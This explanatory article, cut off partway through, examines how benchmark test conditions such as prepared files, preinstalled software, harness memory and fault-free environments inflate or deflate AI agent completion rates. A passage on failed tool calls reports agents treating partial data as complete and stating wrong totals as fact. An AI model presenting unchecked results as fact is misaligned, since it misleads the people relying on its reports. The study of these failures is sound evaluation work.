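# Generous test conditions in agent benchmarks: how clean environments, complete instructions, retries and large budgets affect completion rates

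## What a benchmark completion rate measures

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure how often an AI agent finishes the work. The agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run commands, edit files, click through websites or answer a customer. The main result is usually the completion rate, the share of attempts (or of tasks) that count as successful under a stated rule. Developers quote completion rates when they release a model, and buyers tend to read them as a forecast of how the model will do in their own work. That forecast can be wrong because the benchmark's builders choose the test conditions. The test computer usually has the right files and software, the instructions are meant to be complete, and the agent often has ample time and sometimes a second try. An agent at work may lack some or all of these. In other cases,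 the test conditions are harsher than ordinary use, and the score is too low as a forecast.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 give an idea of the size of the effect. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard set-up of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both scores and a wider gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with an adapted set-up and 49.8% with the standard one.

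*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's analysis of the previous version of the model, describes how the two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. The adapted set-up, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the older part of a long conversation instead of losing it (compaction). Both set-ups use the same games and the same model.

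ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on efficiency as well as completion, so a model can finish every level and still score below 100%. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the metric compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

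### One trial, from instruction to score

The parts of a benchmark task are easier to see in coding benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which reports an audit and repair of the benchmark, likens each task to a timed exam with five parts: a written instruction, an environment, a known-correct solution, a test, and limits on processor, memory and time. In one task, query-optimize, the agent has to speed up a slow database query.

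A run begins when the benchmark's software starts a container, an isolated computer system holding the files and programs that the task's designer put there. The container is the environment, meaning everything the agent can see and change. In other benchmarks, the environment also includes websites, accounts and simulated people. The harness, the software around the model, then sends the model the instruction and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a command, the harness runs it in the container and sends back the output, and the model replies with the next command. On query-optimize, an agent might inspect the tables, time the original query, write a new one and time that. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out. A budget is any limit on turns, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time, money or computing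 resources.

The grader runs only after that. In Terminal-Bench, the grader is test code that inspects what the agent left behind. Other benchmarks may use a set of rules or another language model as the judge. The query-optimize grader required the database file to be byte-for-byte identical to the original, but the instruction did not mention this. An agent could write a correct and fast query and still fail because one of its commands had altered the file. Buchanan and colleagues fixed the task by adding the restriction to the instruction.

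A trial runs from the fresh container to the verdict, and the next trial starts again from the task's initial state. The completion rate is the share of trials that succeed on each task, averaged over all tasks. If an agent makes five trials at each of 89 tasks and 267 of the 445 succeed, its completion rate is 60%, which is also the average chance that a single trial succeeds (pass@1). The same trials give a higher figure if a task counts as completed when at least one trial succeeds (pass@k), and a lower figure if every trial must succeed (pass^k).

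A completion rate also depends on how accurately the benchmark grades each task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two requirements. A task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the skill being tested, and the grader should return a pass if and only if the agent solved the task. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The paper reports that a dummy agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, errors mostly lowered scores. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and most scores rose when they reran 19 agents on the repaired version. Their fitted line implies a gain of about 4.5 points for an agent that had scored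 60%, though the two weakest agents scored lower than before.

### What the score belongs to

A 60% completion rate on a benchmark measures the combination of a model, a harness, a set of tasks and a set of conditions, although people often attribute it to the model alone. Buchanan and colleagues give an example of the harness and time limit interacting. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in one harness than in another because the slower harness was running out of time, and the gap closed when they extended the limit.

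Published scores for different models seldom come from the same scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic around a model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) surveyed earlier results on nine agent benchmarks for a list of widely used models. It found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of those models with the same scaffold.

A test condition is any feature of the set-up other than the model and the goal of the task, so the harness counts as one. For the step from benchmark to real use, four groups of conditions matter most:

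- Prepared and undisturbed environments. The container holds what the task needs and nobody interferes with it, whereas a deployed agent may find a program missing, a website down or a colleague editing the same file.
- Complete instructions. A well-made benchmark task states every requirement that the grader checks, while real users leave things out and expect the agent to ask or to guess sensibly.
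- Repeated attempts. An evaluator can run a task again and keep the better result, as Zeng and colleagues did for games on which the first model scored below 80, but a deployed agent sends an email or issues a refund once.
- Budgets. The evaluator sets a limit on time, tokens or money in advance; in deployment the limit is whatever the owner will pay and however long the user will wait.

Designers have good reasons for these choices, mainly reproducibility, and are not usually trying to make agents look capable. Zhu and colleagues recommend that designers freeze the environment at release, clear all leftovers between tasks and keep the answers out of the agent's reach. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics chips, broke the last two rules by leaving correct answers in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Tasks that rely on the live internet break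 over time. Of the 28 defective tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 43% had problems because a software package, public service or web page had changed after release.

Fair comparison requires uniform conditions, so ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Automatic grading requires complete instructions because a program can check only the requirements that someone wrote down beforehand, and an agent that misses an unwritten requirement has not clearly failed the task. Simulated environments also make testing safer. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, an error that costs no one money when the airline is simulated.

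Unlike the other factors, cost discourages long limits and many trials. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. Testing frontier models on long tasks can cost much more. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 to test GPT-6 Astra once at its highest effort setting with the standard harness.

### Generous compared with what

A test condition is generous when it favours the agent more than the deployment the score is meant to predict. Calling a condition generous therefore requires specifying the deployment. A one-hour time limit is generous if the agent will answer customers who hang up after five minutes, but tight if it will have all night to translate a company's code into another programming language.

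In ARC-AGI-3, a set-up adapted to the model raised its score without overstating the performance many users would get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark's public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

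OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. The adapted harness was therefore a realistic test of how the model will do in Codex, and the official harness was a harsher one. The adapted harness would be generous for a company whose software discards the model's reasoning between requests. OpenAI ran this test itself and has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's later runs with GPT-6 Astra, on games outside the public set, found a difference in the same direction. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, because one allows like-for-like comparison between providers and the other measures performance with a provider's own memory features. Every test condition involves a similar choice between finding the most a model can do and predicting what it will do in use.

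### The condition effect

The difference that a condition makes can be written as a subtraction:

condition effect = completion rate under the benchmark condition − completion rate under the deployment condition

Both rates must come from the same agent and the same tasks. A positive result means the benchmark overstates how often the agent will succeed, and a negative result means the benchmark understates it. For example, an agent that completes 70% of tasks in a tidy container and 55% of the same tasks in a realistic one has a condition effect of 15 points. On ARC, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 with the official harness and 38.3 with Codex-like memory, so the effect is −25 points if Codex-like memory is treated as the deployment condition. These scores measure efficiency rather than completion rate.

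A matched comparison estimates the effect of one test condition by running the same agent on the same tasks and changing only that condition. Averaging the task-by-task differences in results keeps task difficulty from skewing the estimate, because both sides include the same tasks. An agent may still pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next, so each side needs enough trials to average out chance. If two conditions change together, the comparison measures only their combined effect. OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction together for its headline figure, so the 25 points cannot be divided between them.

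ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show how easily a second change slips in. The widely quoted pair is 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. But the first figure comes from the "max" setting of reasoning effort, which governs how much the model thinks before it acts, and the second from "high". The matched pairs are the rows of this table:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference (points) |
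|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The mismatch in the quoted pair matters little, since 37.2 points is close to the 35.9 in the top row. The spread in the last column matters more, because the same change of harness makes a difference of 36 points at one effort setting and 80 at another. The measured effect of a test condition therefore does not automatically carry over to different circumstances.

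Comparing two different benchmarks, one tidy and one realistic, is no substitute. Write R(A, tidy) for an agent's completion rate on benchmark A's tasks under tidy conditions, and so on. Then:

R(A, tidy) − R(B, realistic) = [R(A, tidy) − R(A, realistic)] + [R(A, realistic) − R(B, realistic)]

The first bracket is the condition effect. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks, plus any difference between their graders. Suppose an agent scores 80% on A and 50% on B. Conditions might account for 10 of the 30 points, or 25. The two published scores aren't enough to tell which, because nobody has measured R(A, realistic).

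ARC Prize's *Results* table lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles, and at 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, which withholds the rules and the goal. The 85-point drop can't be attributed to missing instructions alone, because the two benchmarks also differ in the kind of puzzle and in the scoring rule. OpenAI's experiment also suggests that the harness lowered GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3.

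Comparisons between models go wrong in the same way. The table's ARC-AGI-3 column shows GPT-6 at 99.95%, a gain of 92 points over GPT-5.6 in two months, but the GPT-6 figure comes from the provider adapter and the GPT-5.6 figure from the official harness. With the standard harness and maximum effort for both models, the gain is still about 55 points. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI based its announcement of an era of artificial general intelligence on the adapter figure.

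Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice. An evaluator who tests one condition in March and the other in June may therefore be comparing two different models. Testing both conditions over the same days reduces that risk.

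## Materials and software prepared for the task

Much of the effort in office work and programming comes before the part that a benchmark scores. An employee who has to assess a drug's shelf life must first find the right test records on the company's shared drives. A programmer who has to fix a bug in an unfamiliar project must first install the libraries it depends on and get its tests to run. In many benchmarks, the task's author selects only the relevant files and installs the software before the agent starts.

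SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects, supplies the agent with a Docker image, a saved container that already holds every dependency of one exact version of a project. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a coding environment as a series of layers. With the project's files and a terminal, the agent can move around in the files and edit them, but it needs the image to run the project's own code. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) lists things that a SWE-bench workspace leaves out, including a company's private code libraries, its coding conventions and the many extensions that a working programmer has installed.

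Some deployed agents get similar preparation. An accountant who attaches the three relevant spreadsheets, instead of giving the agent access to the firm's whole document store, provides roughly what a benchmark would.

An early result suggested that preparing the materials and software could have a large effect on completion rates. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, at three levels of preparation. An agent built on the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 44% when the output of the research code was already in the environment, 33% when it had to run a ready-made Docker command, and 16% when it had to install the dependencies and work out the right command. Because the last level added both tasks at once, the drop from 33% to 16% cannot be attributed to installation alone.

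### Nine files or the whole company

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) ran a matched comparison of file selection. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company, PharmaCo, from a real company's donated records, which they rewrote so that none matched a real product or person. An agent in PharmaCo occupies an employee's seat on a particular date, which determines what it can see and change. From each of two seats, an agent could see 775 files, most of them on shared drives and few relevant to any one task.

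Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote tasks based on past events at the company and merged them into one set of eight, with 72 grading criteria in total. The tasks include a supplier-change audit and a shelf-life assessment. Each expert also built a small environment for every task by picking files from the company's records, but could not add, summarise, rename or reorganise anything. The median selection was nine files, which is about 1% of the files available in the four tasks where the employee could see 775.

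Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted every task eight times, four times with everything the employee could see and twice with each expert's selection, for a total of 192 runs. The instructions, grading criteria, agent settings and computing budget were the same in both conditions, and runs alternated between the conditions over the same few days.

| Measure | Everything the employee could see | Expert-picked files |
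|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Criteria for which the agent read enough evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |
| Tool calls before first reaching enough evidence | 12.1 | 7.8 |

The condition effect is 8.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 15.6. This is a difference in the share of criteria passed, not tasks completed, and an agent can meet most of a task's criteria and still hand in something unusable. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks, and Hua and Lian warn that its true coverage may differ from 95%. No single task produced the result, since leaving out any one of them gives an effect between 6.4 and 11.8 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, also graded most of the criteria, but human experts agreed with 93.8% of a sample of 240 grades, and agreement was similar under both conditions.

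Expert selection also changed the gaps between the agents. Claude Opus 5 rose from 79.5% to 85.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 59.7% to 66.7%, and Grok 4.6 from 65.3% to 78.1%. Opus led Grok by 14.2 points when the agents had the whole company's files, but by only 7.7 when experts picked the files. A buyer who saw only the results with expert-picked files would underestimate the difference between the two agents in an office where they have to find their own material.

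The effect varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Passed, everything visible | Passed, expert-picked files | Difference (points) | Evidence read, everything visible | Evidence read, expert-picked files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-change audit | 59.4% | 86.5% | +27.1 | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| Records integrity | 66.7% | 84.3% | +17.6 | 73.8% | 92.4% |
| Authority response | 66.7% | 78.0% | +11.3 | 71.0% | 95.8% |
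| Stability update | 64.4% | 74.2% | +9.8 | 76.2% | 88.5% |
| Qualification sweep | 75.0% | 81.7% | +6.7 | 72.9% | 93.2% |
| Overwrap position | 68.9% | 73.5% | +4.5 | 76.0% | 92.2% |
| Shelf-life assessment | 70.0% | 73.3% | +3.3 | 77.6% | 88.1% |
| Validation defense | 78.7% | 65.7% | −13.0 | 78.5% | 78.5% |

In validation defense, by contrast, agents did worse with the experts' files. They found the evidence equally often under both conditions, but once they had found it, they passed only 78.6% of criteria with the experts' files, compared with 92.9% with access to the whole company's records. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that an agent needs in order to understand the evidence. If so, their tidier environment made the task harder than it would be in practice.

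### How much of the gap comes from finding the evidence

Expert selection could help an agent in two ways: by making the evidence easier to find, or by making it easier to use well, with fewer irrelevant documents to confuse matters. Hua and Lian logged what each agent read, so it is possible to separate the two. The pass rate breaks down as follows:

P(pass) = P(access) × P(pass given access) + P(no access) × P(pass given no access)

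Access means that the agent read every document in at least one set that the experts had judged sufficient for the criterion. An agent can pass without access, because it may reach the right answer by another route. The raw counts give these values:

| Quantity | Everything the employee could see | Expert-picked files |
|---|---|---|
| P(access) | 72.9% | 90.4% |
| P(pass given access) | 84.2% | 82.7% |
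| P(pass given no access) | 23.2% | 22.2% |

For the whole company, the formula gives:

0.729 × 0.842 + 0.271 × 0.232 ≈ 68%

Now suppose that agents in the whole company had found the evidence as often as they did with expert-picked files, but had used it no better than before. Only the access rate changes:

0.904 × 0.842 + 0.096 × 0.232 ≈ 78%

The pass rate with the experts' files was 76.9% in the raw counts, so better access accounts for the whole gap and slightly more. The reverse substitution, which keeps the whole company's access rate but uses the pass rates from the experts' files, gives 0.729 × 0.827 + 0.271 × 0.222, or about 66%, which is no improvement.

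The calculation assumes that agents would have done as well on the evidence they missed as on the evidence they found. That may be too optimistic, because criteria with hard-to-find evidence may also be harder to meet. Hua and Lian therefore treat the pass rates after access as descriptive. Results also differ by agent. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 22.3 points in access but only 6.9 in criteria passed, while Grok 4.6 gained 17.5 in access and 12.8 in criteria passed. Finding the evidence explains the average well, but not every agent's gain or the result on validation defense.

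Two other experiments support the view that search is a large part of the difficulty. *OR-Space* (2026), a benchmark of industrial planning and optimisation problems, compares a workspace of separate files with a single prompt that contains the full text of the same files. The prompt removes the work of locating and opening files but leaves in any clutter. On tasks that involved revising existing code, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% with the prompt and 81% with the files. On tasks that involved building a new model, it scored 72% both ways.

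In the other experiment, *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents on the same cases with and without irrelevant records. With the extra records, the DeepSeek agent made an average of 1.65 more requests for information per case, and the GLM agent made 0.67 more. The Qwen agent made 0.33 more, a difference that could be due to chance. A deployed agent with a tight budget could run out of calls because of this extra searching, even if it would have found everything with a larger budget.

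### Who picks the files

Hua and Lian also tested how much the score depends on which expert made the selection. Switching from one expert's environment to the other's changed the pass rate on the same task by 6.6 points on average, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 9.2. That is about a third of the 19.8-point gap between the strongest and weakest agents when they could see the whole company. They conclude that experts make different but reasonable choices, which can change a score substantially.

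The 6.6 points probably overstate the effect of the choice of files, because some of that figure is ordinary variation between runs. It averages the size of each difference and ignores its direction, so chance variation raises it instead of cancelling out. In three of the eight tasks, the two experts had picked exactly the same files. In one of these, the shelf-life assessment, agents passed 70.0% of the criteria with access to all the company's files, 66.7% with one expert's files and 73.3% across the runs with either expert's files. The rate with the other expert's files must then have been 80.0%. The 13.3-point difference between the two experts' rates, each based on 30 graded criteria, equals the largest that Hua and Lian report for any task, even though the files were identical.

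The case for checking an expert's selection is stronger. On the authority-response task, one expert's first selection omitted a document that all 14 criteria depended on. A review before the runs caught this, and the expert added the file. Without that review, the agents would have scored much lower on this task for a reason unrelated to their ability.

Prepared materials can also give away answers. Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *FDE-Bench* that early versions of their task specifications repeated 58 of the 61 constants that the hidden checks tested for. A script that only copied the specification into configuration files solved their pilot tasks. They discarded the pilot results and rewrote the specifications.

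### Software installed in advance

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest estimate of the effect of preinstalled software. The researchers had frontier models fix software issues using the OpenHands harness, once in the usual Docker image with the project's dependencies and test tools, and once in a bare Ubuntu Linux system with only the project's code. In the bare system, the share of issues resolved was 3.0 to 13.9 percentage points lower, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers wanted to show that agents can produce useful training data without a prepared environment, so a small drop suited their argument. Still, little besides the prepared software differed between the two runs, so the drop is a condition effect.

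A model can often work out a fix by reading the code, and this experiment required only the fix, which may explain why the drop was small even though the agent could no longer run the project. Many deployments also require a working installation.

*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on separate parts of a software task and on the whole task, using 489 issues from three versions of SWE-bench. In the isolated setting, an agent builds the environment, fixes the code or writes tests for the fix, with the other parts already supplied. In the full-cycle setting, it receives the bare project and a description of the issue, and must do all three. Another AI agent grades each job by reviewing and running the code, and a solution counts only if it earns full marks. The best of six models solved 13.5% of the full cycles. In the isolated setting, the same six models solved between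 29% and 40% of the code fixes.

It would be a mistake to read the difference as the effect of taking away a prepared environment. A full cycle counts as solved only if all three jobs are perfect, and three demanding requirements are harder to meet than one even if the agent does each job exactly as well as before. Multiplying the three isolated rates gives a rough idea of what this stricter rule would do alone, if success at one job were independent of success at the others:

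| Model | Environment alone | Code fix alone | Tests alone | Product of the three | Full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% | 40.1% | 67.3% | 21.1% | 12.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.0% | 37.8% | 60.5% | 16.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.8% | 39.7% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 66.5% | 28.8% | 46.0% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.3% | 34.5% | 52.1% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.4% | 30.9% | 33.3% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

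The stricter rule would lower GPT-5.4's rate from 39.7% to 12.0%, and its actual full-cycle rate was 10.8%. For four of the six models, the product is within about three points of the actual full-cycle rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 scored almost nine points below the product, so combining the jobs may have lowered their rates further.

The grading rules also differ between the two settings. In isolation, a code fix earned full marks for running only if it passed all the benchmark's own tests for the issue and broke nothing else. In the full cycle, passing "almost all" tests was enough, and the tests were the agent's own unless the grader judged them poor. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average mark for running its fixes rose from 57% in isolation to 90% in the full cycle. Guan and colleagues attribute the rise to the experience of writing, running and repairing code in one session, but the easier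 standard may also explain some of it. SWE-Cycle usefully measures how rarely these models, since overtaken by newer ones, did the whole job perfectly, but it does not isolate how much a prepared environment helps.

FDE-Bench tests agents on the preparation itself. In each of its 136 tasks, the agent receives a finished application and must write the configuration that gets it running, with its services connected and monitored. Some tasks involve a single container, and others involve a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system for running many containers together. Seven models completed between 52.9% and 75.0% of the tasks. The most common failure, in 110 of 313 failed runs, was that the software built successfully but the services did not start and stay ready.

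These rates measure how well agents configure deployments, but they can't show the effect of preparing the configuration in advance, because there is no version of the same tasks with that work already done. In 70 FDE-Bench tasks the agent repairs a broken configuration, and in the other 66 it writes one from scratch. The models averaged 82.0% on the repairs and 51.3% on the new configurations. The 30.7-point gap combines any benefit of starting with most of the work done with any difference in difficulty, since the two groups contain different tasks, as Ding and colleagues point out. A matched comparison would delete the broken configuration from each repair task and have the same agents write a new one for the same application.

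Results on set-up tasks also depend heavily on what counts as a working installation. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a study of the set-up system SetupX in which 90% of projects passed a check that scanned the code for missing libraries, but only 38% passed when the researchers loaded the libraries inside the container. Anyone comparing a prepared environment with one the agent built should therefore use the same demanding check on both.

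Matched comparisons on existing tasks miss another effect of preparation, which is that a benchmark can include only the projects its authors manage to prepare. *SWE-Compass* (2025) tried to create a working environment automatically for each selected code change and succeeded for about 2%. Expert help raised the share to about 8%, and the rest were left out of the benchmark. Some may have failed for reasons that would not affect a company working on its own code, but a deployed agent will also encounter projects that are hard to install, and a benchmark built this way contains few of them.

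### When a clean environment is stricter

A fresh container removes obstacles, but also anything the agent was relying on without noticing. This happened in *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026), where AI agents built 198 benchmark tasks from real software projects. After each stage, the system copied the agent's files into a fresh container and reran the scripts. For 108 of the tasks, at least one rerun failed.

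There were 170 failures. In 82 of them, the build depended on something left over in the agent's own container, such as a library the agent had installed earlier but not recorded. In another 47, the test scripts did not work in the new environment. The agents received the error reports and corrected every task before the system accepted it, so these faults are not in the finished benchmark. A check inside the agent's own container would have missed many of them.

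FDE-Bench applies the same standard to the agents it tests. The grader collects the configuration files, shuts down everything the agent had running and rebuilds the deployment from the files alone. An agent gets no credit for a service that worked only because it started a container by hand. This test is realistic for a company that will install the software on other machines or rebuild it after a crash, but it is too strict for someone who wants a script to run once on a computer where whatever the agent left behind will still be there. For that user, a completion rate under fresh-container grading can understate how often the agent's work would be satisfactory.

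### Controls

The most direct way to avoid selecting files that make agents look better is to fix the environment before anyone writes the task. Hua and Lian did this by defining what each employee could see on a given date before introducing the work. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, did something similar with 200 tasks from real sessions on a commercial agent platform. They chose a user's request, restored the files as they were just before it, and excluded everything created later. Human reviewers still discarded tasks with missing context or unresolved ambiguity, so the benchmark remains somewhat tidied.

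Designers of a large environment need to check that the task is still possible. Two reviewers who had not seen the agents' output judged whether the employee's files held enough evidence for each of PharmaCo's 72 criteria. They agreed on 66, and the review found one real gap, which Hua and Lian filled before the experiment. Without this step, a low score from an agent with access to the whole company's files could mean that the evidence was missing.

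If a benchmark uses selected files, its report should state who selected them, by what rule, how many there are and how many the worker would normally see. Readers can judge much better how far to trust the score as a forecast if they know, for example, that the person who wrote the task picked nine files out of 775. Having a second person select files independently shows whether the score depends on who selects them. The shelf-life result suggests adding a baseline to this test by running one person's selection several times and counting only the variation between selectors that exceeds the variation between those repeats.

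Logs of what the agent read make the result much easier to interpret, because they separate a failure to find the evidence from a failure to use it. Hua and Lian counted a document as read only if a tool had returned the relevant content to the agent, not if the agent had just seen its name in a list. Two people independently labelled a sample and agreed on 89.6% of cases. About 2% of cases remained unclear. When Hua and Lian recalculated the access gap with these counted in the most extreme ways, it stayed between 15.2 and 19.6 points.

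For software, the corresponding control is to run the same agent on the same issues in a prepared image and in a bare system, then grade both sets of fixes in identical containers. If the deployed agent will also have to deliver a working installation, the evaluator should score the installation separately to distinguish a failed set-up from a wrong fix.

With such controls, WorkWorlds cost about $18,000 for eight tasks at one company, including about $13,000 for the experts. Microsoft recommends that a team choosing between models run five to ten of its own common tasks in its own workspaces, with everything that is normally there. This is cheaper and removes most of the guesswork about materials and software, but with so few tasks the uncertainty will be at least as large as in WorkWorlds, and a difference of a few points between two models will mean little.

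## Environments where nothing goes wrong

Most benchmarks shield the agent from disruptions while it works. In ordinary use, a web service may refuse a request because the agent has sent too many (a rate limit), a login may expire halfway through a form, or a pop-up may cover the button the agent was about to press. A website may have changed since last week, and a colleague may edit a spreadsheet after the agent has read it. In a sealed container, these things happen only if the designer arranges them.

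Isolation also removes consequences that outlast the run. The evaluator deletes the container afterwards, and any mistaken order or closed account disappears with it. On a real device, such mistakes can be permanent. *MobileGym* (2026), which presents a phone simulator, describes an attempt to repeat 67 simulated tasks on a real phone. The researchers had to drop eight tasks, four because they would have had irreversible effects and four because they needed a starting state, such as an invented history of meetings, that the researchers could not reproduce on the phone.

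Even rare disturbances matter on long tasks. If each tool call fails with probability λ, independently of the others, the chance that a run of n calls includes at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − λ)^n

If each tool call has an independent 1% chance of failing, about 10% of 10-call runs and 63% of 100-call runs will include at least one failure. Real failures often cluster, because an outage breaks many calls in a row, so the same failure rate affects fewer runs.

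### How one failed call spreads

One bad tool result can make everything after it wrong, even if the agent makes no further mistake. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, describe an agent that had to add up revenue. The tool returned only half the rows, with no error message. The agent took them for the whole table, added them up correctly and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A budget based on the reported total would also have been wrong.

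The example comes from an experiment with 30 multi-step tasks in which agents used real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers made a chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways, and every task had another route to the right answer. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the share of correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. These recovery rates are not condition effects, since an agent can also fail a task when every tool works. In another 6% to 26% of runs, depending on the agent, it stated a wrong answer as fact. What the tool returned made a large difference:

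| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Failure reported, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data without an error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Agents mostly recognised explicit refusals but often treated partial data as complete. To check that the content of the response caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the faulty call returned. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit refusal.

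The 38.3% in the table probably understates how often partial data leads to wrong answers. In 17 of the 324 runs, the agent never made the call that the researchers had planned to disturb, and in another 84 the result contained nothing to cut. The other 223 runs had incomplete data. If all the wrong answers came from those runs, the rate among them was about 56%.

Instructing the agent never to invent data lowered the overall rate of wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not help with partial data, because an agent cannot report a gap it has not noticed. Adding a second model to monitor the agent, along with automatic checks of the agent's answers, raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut wrong ones to 10.8%. This combination helped least with partial data, where wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%.

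Agents can also misread an error they notice, for example by treating a brief network fault as permanent. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested this with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the website and can replace a page with an error message. It also ran the same tasks with the proxy passing everything through unchanged, for a matched comparison. The agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

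| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with an instruction to refresh the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live websites) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL (copies of popular websites) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% |

On WebArena, the average run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2 because agents declared the task impossible almost at once. Telling agents to refresh removed nearly all of the effect on WebVoyager, some on WebArena and none on REAL. Newer agents may refresh without being told, so these drops are a poor guide to how they would perform. But the WebVoyager result shows that one missing line in the prompt can cause a 40-point drop, and a company could add that line before deployment.

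Retrying works only for some faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) classes brief timeouts, dropped connections and temporary rate limits as recoverable, but not a rate limit caused by a suspended account. In *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success rate after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. When a tool returned out-of-date information, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever remedy the researchers tried.

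### How far completion rates fall

The broadest matched comparison is AnTrap, a benchmark of 236 tasks on simulated Android phones. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on the tasks undisturbed and then with each of ten kinds of disturbance. They designed the disturbances to keep every task possible, and people did almost as well with them as without, which suggests the design worked. Every model's average score fell, by 4.3 to 15.4 percentage points, with a mean drop of 7.5 points.

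| | Undisturbed | Average with disturbances | Pop-ups, alerts and app switches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 66.5% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think | 69.5% | 62.4% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 56.6% | 55.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.7% | 21.8% | 28.0% |

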